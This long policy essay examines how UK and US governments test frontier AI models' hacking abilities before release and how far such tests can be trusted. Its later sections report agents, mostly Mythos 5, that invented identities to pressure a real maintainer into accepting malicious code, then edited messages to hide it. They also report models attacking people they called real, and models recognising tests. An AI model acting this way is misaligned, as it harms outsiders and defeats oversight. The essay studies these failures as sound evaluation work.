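GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Many headlines reported the five-hour figure, but the median is a better guide to what the model normally needs. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. The contrast doesn't show how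 much faster the model was than a human attacker.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of human defenders. The network ran automated protection software, but no AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, according to Help Net Security. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer weaknesses to find but also less to search through.

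The misconfigured router is the most important flaw in the test. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models started "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got partway in. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

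The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed. But AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. It considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a person might improve them. It also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. This is useful outside confirmation of a developer's own assessment, though it comes from a single range.

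Results on Zero Energy can't simply be added to the earlier trend line, because AISI believes it is much harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, and has so far tested only OpenAI's models on it. Other tests do support the finding of a large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges.

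AISI also used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of a real network, its own research platform. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step weakness that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI said a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only one case, but it shows a benefit of the same skill, because AISI found the problem before an attacker did.

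### How much time does early access buy?

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning of a dangerous ability and malicious people putting it to practical use. Defenders can use this time to repair their systems. Early access gives them more of it, but often not much more.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, so the British government had about a week's notice. It already had reason to expect a strong result, because GPT-6 Astra, which could solve the same range, had been on the market since September.

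A much larger part of the buffer comes from the time open-weight models take to catch up. Anyone can run these without safeguards, so they are the easiest way for an attacker to get such an ability. AISI found in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. However, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

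Kimi K3 gives some idea of how long governments have before a new model's abilities become widely available. It came out only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and was about to become freely downloadable. It averaged five fewer steps than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so it had some of the same ability but had not fully caught up.

A week of early access adds only about 3% to 6% to the four to seven months a government has after release to prepare for open-weight copies. The week matters more if someone can quickly jailbreak the public version, because the danger then begins at release, and the developer may still be able to fix flaws that testers find beforehand.

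Early access made a bigger difference for Mythos Preview, because AISI could not have waited for a public release to test it. But AISI had published similar results for GPT-5.5 by early May, so without access to Mythos Preview it would have learned of the change just a few weeks later.

The shrinking gap leaves defenders less time, as AISI warned in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It also leaves testers less time. Zero Energy took five months to build, about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up. If AISI waits until models outgrow one range before starting on a harder one, freely downloadable models may have the new ability by the time the new range is ready.

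## How do governments act on what they learn?

Governments mostly act on test results by advising the developer, repairing their own systems and warning everyone else. They can seldom stop a release. In the Zero Energy case, Britain warned the public two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the organisations at risk had no advance notice, although early access had given the government a little. The response to Mythos Preview in April was faster and came while Anthropic was still restricting the model. Britain published both sets of results, whereas US officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

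### Who can act on a result?

The developer learns of the findings first and has the most freedom to act on them. It can fix a flaw, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or delay the launch. The findings then go to people with less control over the model.

| Step | Who can act | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | AISI or CAISI | No, though the developer can |
| Briefing leaders | Ministers, the White House, security agencies | British ministers cannot; Washington can ask for limits or use export controls |
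| Protecting public systems | Government departments and cyber agencies | No |
| Public warnings | Testing bodies and cyber agencies | No |
| New laws | Parliament, Congress | Only by creating a new power |

The European Commission is the main exception, because it can keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases.

Testing bodies don't decide what a government should do about their findings. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the UK government said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. CAISI is in an even weaker position. Its duties in theory include coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, but no law sets them out, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer cites a Politico report that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the treasury and commerce secretaries were among those who weighed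 in when the White House first responded to Mythos. None of them has a legal duty to wait for CAISI's results.

### Zero Energy, from test to warning

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI publishes the model's system card at launch |
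| 29 November | AISI's directors write to the prime minister |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham cites the letter to MPs |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the results, and the National Cyber Security Centre issues advice |

TRT Haber reported that Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before he spoke on 30 November, but did not say how long before. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written 12 days after the launch, is the only dated document. Officials may have told him earlier in private.

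The published quotations from the letter describe a broader danger than hacking. AISI warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said it was highly uncertain about its main conclusion, that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Burnham kept that qualification when he read the conclusion to MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, but had not yet spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose models had beaten the range.

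The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, gave the practical advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote the piece, which came out on the same day as AISI's results. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, NCSC specialists had reviewed the range's design and had not found a complete route to the target, but the models did.

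Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks without human help. He said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

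Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's summary. He also advised them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and fix flaws in the rest within hours, not days. If an old internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, its owner should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new, but he wanted organisations to do it faster.

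### How much of the warning came before release?

According to Constantin's dates, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. The public warning came 18 days later, 14 days after the model's release.

The four days between the end of the tests and the launch were too short for most repairs. Even if AISI had told a department everything on the first evening, the department would not have finished a repair before the launch by matching the eight days that the British government's monitoring service had recently achieved.

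The two weeks after the launch may have harmed defenders less than this suggests. The public model had safeguards that AISI's version lacked. Organisations also had a general warning in early November, when NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. OpenAI had publicly rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in September. Organisations that ignored these warnings might also have ignored one from AISI.

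AISI would also have found it hard to publish before the launch, because its access depends on the developer's goodwill and a report on an unreleased product would reveal a commercial secret. The NCSC could have warned power companies or banks privately without naming the model, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

The delay looks worse given how soon open-weight models are expected to catch up. Haigh expected them to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, based on an AISI estimate that they lag the best closed models by four to six months. By 1 December, 89 days had passed since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, about half of a six-month lag and nearly three-quarters of a four-month one. Press accounts give dates only for the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, so AISI may have learned of the danger some time earlier, from the older model.

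Early access did buy time in this case, but only for the government. Everyone else depended on how quickly officials published.

### The response to Mythos Preview

In April, AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, less than half the time it took with GPT-6.2 Astra. More importantly, only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use the model, so defenders got an outside assessment before the general public, including most criminals, had access.

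AISI told security teams to apply updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. Infosecurity Magazine also mentions a joint post on using AI for defence that AISI and the NCSC published on 30 March, eight days before the announcement. It is unclear whether AISI had Mythos Preview by then. If it did, this may be a rare case of early access shaping public advice before anyone outside knew about the model.

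UK ministers then wrote an open letter telling business leaders to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. They said AISI gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what models could do. The letter is the clearest sign of what AISI's early access added in April. Anthropic had already described the model's hacking skill but had a commercial interest in the claim, and ministers could now cite their own testers.

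The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, went further in a joint statement. They advised firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to ensure they could recover quickly from disruption. They also referred firms to a webinar on frontier AI held on 14 May. In June, in NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the cyber agencies of all five countries in the Five Eyes alliance called on leaders to act.

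These documents record what the authorities asked for. There is much less evidence of what any bank or infrastructure operator changed as a result, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public.

The US government also reacted to Mythos. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held one meeting with technology and cyber companies and another with trade groups. It also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The executive order that followed in June took a voluntary approach instead. Anthropic's own announcement may have been enough to prompt these steps, so they are hard to attribute to government testing.

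### Protecting public systems

Officials cannot learn which of their own computers are weak from a test on a simulated network. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British technology department (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), makes this point and describes work to apply frontier models to the government's own defences. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which DSIT and NCSC run together, leads the work. AISI, which measures the models' hacking skill, also helped to use it for defence in a case study.

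In October, Kanishka Narayan set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A month later, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of them. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, but the government has not said who they were. It is also unclear which model they used, so AISI may never have tested it. Still, the attack shows that seven months of warnings had not made a major department safe. Burnham also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the rise may be because victims are better at recognising them.

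### Law and diplomacy move more slowly

The spring letter to business leaders said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going through Parliament and that a national cyber action plan would follow "shortly". At the start of December, the bill was still not law and the plan was due the following week, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between the letter and December.

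The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. All these duties fall on organisations that could be attacked. The bill would not let ministers delay a model's release. It was already in Parliament by the spring, so AISI's results on Mythos Preview did not prompt it. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition for AI developers to operate in the country.

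Diplomatic gestures are quicker but have had no binding power so far. Burnham used AISI's letter to support his planned G20 agreement on human control of AI. The Zero Energy results are only partly relevant to that agreement, because the tests measured whether models could take over a network when told to, not whether people could keep control of the models. Britain's warnings depend on access to developers' laboratories and technology. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged developers to open both to testing, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

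### The June limits on CAISI

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI, its AI-testing unit. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

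The reported instruction covered publication but not testing. It is consistent with the order, which did not mention CAISI. If the government was about to classify its benchmark, it might not have wanted CAISI to publish similar results in the meantime.

CAISI had defenders in the Senate. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited the Journal's story and called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading American developers. It also praised CAISI for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones, which supported publishing findings, but mainly those about rivals.

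The pause did not stop AISI from publishing the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, before the White House had finalised its testing framework. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or they may have relaxed the instruction by then. It is unclear whether they ever formally lifted it. CAISI's director resigned that month, although the White House had been emphasising the centre's role in evaluating frontier models, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

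### Is secrecy worth the cost?

Secrecy protects attack methods and test questions, and classified testing can draw on intelligence that no agency would put in a public report. Developers may also share more if they know that a bad result will stay private.

A government can publish part of what it knows and withhold the rest. On 2 December the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat and called for faster upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Naming the systems could have helped attackers target them. But a bank reading the statement could not tell whether its own systems were affected, and the agencies set no deadline or technical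 requirements.

Allies can also be at a disadvantage. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published in April by New Zealand's NCSC, relied on Anthropic's own account of what Mythos Preview could do. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, so its officials may have known more in private, but the businesses they were advising had only Anthropic's account.

When tests are classified, outside researchers lose the chance to find mistakes. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start on Zero Energy, so readers could discount the result. People outside the agencies involved might never learn of a similar error in a classified test. Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism of the American system in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), pointing out that the NSA's director both sets the standard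 for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

Liu's remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluation standards without making the secrets public. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra review would take time, which is a drawback when the government has a model for only 30 days.

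Secrecy also makes the agencies that pass on warnings more important. CISA is supposed to help hospitals, banks and local utilities defend themselves, and a small water company that cannot read a classified assessment needs someone there to tell it what to fix. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

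The case for secrecy is therefore strong for attack methods but weak for overall scores. Hearing that a model solved a range in 15 hours tells little to an attacker who can already use the model, but it may tell a lot to a company deciding whether to replace an old server. A blanket pause like the one reported in June would withhold the scores along with the methods.

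## How far can governments rely on these tests?

A government can rely on a test more when a model does something dangerous than when it doesn't. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test. Failure is weaker evidence, because the tester may have had an early version of the model, too little time or poor tools. Testers can also examine only the models they can get. The testing itself can be risky, and in July 2026 AISI's tests put people outside the institute at risk.

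### Is the tested model the one people use?

Developers often keep changing a model while governments test it. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did better at hacking than the first version the AI Security Institute tested. A government that saw only the first results might have prepared for a weaker model than the one in use.

The released version can also be weaker than the one tested. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. Results for one version are a poor guide to how its successor will behave. In AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

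Developers can change safeguards faster than models, and can patch a filter as late as launch day. A tester's report may therefore be out of date by launch, whether the tester found a jailbreak or found that the filters held.

Testers could deal with much of this by repeating a small sample of their tests on the released version and looking further only if the results differed. The public version may refuse tasks that the test version attempted, so the developer would have to help, either by supplying a copy of the final model without safeguards or at least by listing what it had changed since the test. CAISI's agreements already provide for assessment after release, so this would not need a new kind of agreement.

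### How much can testers do in a few days?

Known test periods in 2025 and 2026 range from a few days to several months. The figures below mix calendar time with hours of work. Two of the five tests were government tests.

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI on safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Several months |
| METR on GPT-5's autonomy, 2025 | Three weeks |
| FAR.AI on GPT-5's safeguards, 2025 | 80 hours of work in one week |
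| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1's safeguards, 2026 | About 74 hours of work |
| AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking, 2026 | Four days |

Four days is less restrictive if the test is automatic, because its runs can overlap. At the median run time, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have taken about 185 hours one after another, so the institute must have done several at once to finish in four days. Adding staff is harder, and someone still has to check the runs and design a new test if the old one turns out to be too easy.

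Short tests are particularly bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fixed share of runs, and a tester sees no failures in *n* independent runs. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Cost does not always prevent more runs, since 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. But the formula covers only failures that can occur in the test, and no number of runs on a simulated network will show how a model behaves after weeks of work inside a real company.

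Short tests can miss worrying behaviour, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting its staff use it more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to test in 24 hours.

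The think tank concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. This is a good approach for a model that the developer can restrict or withdraw, but it works less well for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw.

### What happens when a model is missing?

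A government that doesn't test one model can misjudge when an advance happened and how large it was. In this invented example, four models take the same hacking test, but the developer of Model C does not submit the model to the government.

| Model | Release | Real score | Score the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 20 | 20 |
| B | March | 25 | 25 |
| C | May | 55 | – |
| D | July | 60 | 60 |

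The best score rose by 30 points in May. The government records no change until July, when it sees a rise of 35 points, so the jump appears two months late and five points too large. The government may also credit the advance to the developer of Model D, although Model D scored only five points higher than Model C. If officials instead draw a straight line between the March and July scores, they will see steady progress and miss the sudden rise in May.

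Jumps in model performance are hard to interpret even with more complete data. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI was unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a faster trend or a single leap. Such a judgement is harder when a model is missing from the data.

Anthropic's decision not to give AISI Mythos 5.1 probably distorted the trend less than in the example, because the model was only somewhat better at hacking than Mythos 5. A government can also fill the gap in its data by testing the model after release and recording the result under the original date. In the example, that would correct the record of progress, but officials would still have lost two months in which they could have prepared.

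Governments also choose which models to test. In 2024 AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

Models from outside the United States often reach British and American testers only after release, as China's Kimi K3 seems to have done. If the weights are open, testers can then examine the same model everyone else has, for as long as they like and without the developer's permission, but they can't warn anyone before the launch.

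Testing before release can miss models that developers use internally but do not plan to release, even though such models can cause harm outside the company. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident used GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, which the company had not named and has since taken offline. It is not publicly known whether any government had tested the second model.

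### Can the same test be too low and too high?

A test result can understate what a skilled attacker could do with a model and overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success in a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability. The model might do more with better prompts, better tools or a larger budget. AISI's work on scaffolds supports this.

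According to Help Net Security, AISI's Zero Energy tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled attacker working with a model might notice when it was wasting time on a dead end, or supply a stolen password that it could not get by itself.

The help an ordinary customer can get depends more on a model's safeguards than on its underlying capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about the same as the older Opus 4.8 on tasks that triggered Fable 5's safety classifiers. A government that tested only Mythos 5 would therefore have overestimated the help available to most people, unless they could get past the classifiers.

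Scores can also be inflated because a model saw a public test during training and learned the answers without acquiring the general skill. CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and that Scale withholds data so models cannot learn it in advance. The roughly 30 frontier models tested generally answered around 50% of questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

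Scale has a commercial interest in telling governments that they need their own tests, but the argument is sound. Like most tests of this kind, DualChem doesn't show how much a model would help different users. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly may help a chemist a great deal but a beginner very little, because the beginner might not know which answers to trust. Measuring that difference would require a study of people using the model.

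Publishing several results for each model would help with most of these problems. A tester could give one score for the model without safeguards and another for the public product, and state the tools, budget and amount of human help in each case. Governments would still be unsure how the model behaves outside tests, because models increasingly show signs of recognising tests and are becoming harder to monitor.

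### What went wrong in AISI's July tests?

In AISI's cyber exercise of 25 to 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, according to AISI, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. But the institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

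AISI had asked the agents to solve a difficult challenge, not to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not specifically forbidden them to use that access against outsiders, an instruction that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

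| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 clearly behaved worst, but the percentages don't reliably estimate how often it would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents reused its accounts. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. Even if those runs were independent, a model that fails as much as 28% of the time could plausibly get through nine without a failure.

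AISI noticed the problem three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It had no system for watching these tests as they ran. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough, and called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests and the environments they run in. The NCSC supported the work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, which lasted about two months. AISI still tested Astra before release, but presumably without some of its riskiest tests. An accident can therefore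 limit what a government learns about a model, as well as damage trust.

Private testing has had similar accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The company's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial search of its records, and found no other cases as severe.

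On 23 October, AISI published a further investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had attacked people who were not part of the test. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called these people simulated characters. The researchers took the model's summary of its own earlier work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked it directly whether an attack would cause harm.

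After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the rules and would hurt someone real, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm.

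Governments that test a model's behaviour by questioning it also have to watch it work, because it can give the right answer about what is permitted and then do something else during a long, difficult task. The experiment was a simulation, which may not reproduce how the model would treat a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model writes in its reasoning that nothing around it is real. In July, Mythos 5 had written this about real people.

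Kanishka Narayan defended the institute in August, saying it was set up to identify new behaviour like this and share its findings. He has a point, since nobody had designed a test for an agent that would invent people to win an argument about code. But the October study found similar behaviour in several models without using the internet, which suggests that testers can now learn a lot about it safely. AISI's new controls may make some tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. That loss of realism seems acceptable if AISI says which tools the agents lacked.

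### What does a passed test justify saying?

A model passes a test of dangerous ability if it doesn't complete the task. The tester then knows that a particular version did not complete the task in a given number of runs, with certain tools and a certain budget. The tester can compare this result with those of other models tested in the same way, but can't conclude that the model lacks the ability or that a later version will lack it.

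If a system passes a test of its safeguards, the testers looked for a way around them and did not find one. How reassuring that is depends partly on how common such weaknesses are. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Suppose, then, that a new system has a 95% chance of having one, and that a team of testers would find it 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a jailbreak exists falls only to 88% (0.38 ÷ 0.43). If the team would find 95% of existing jailbreaks, the chance would fall to 49%. Governments therefore need to know how good the testers are at finding flaws before they can interpret a pass.

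A pass also becomes less informative over time, even if the developer never changes the model. People build better tools for it, discover new jailbreaks, and can combine it with other models that did not exist at the time of the test. A minister could accurately tell Parliament that AISI's experts spent two weeks in November attacking a model's safeguards without getting past them, but that result would not justify telling a hospital in March that it can put off updating its computers.
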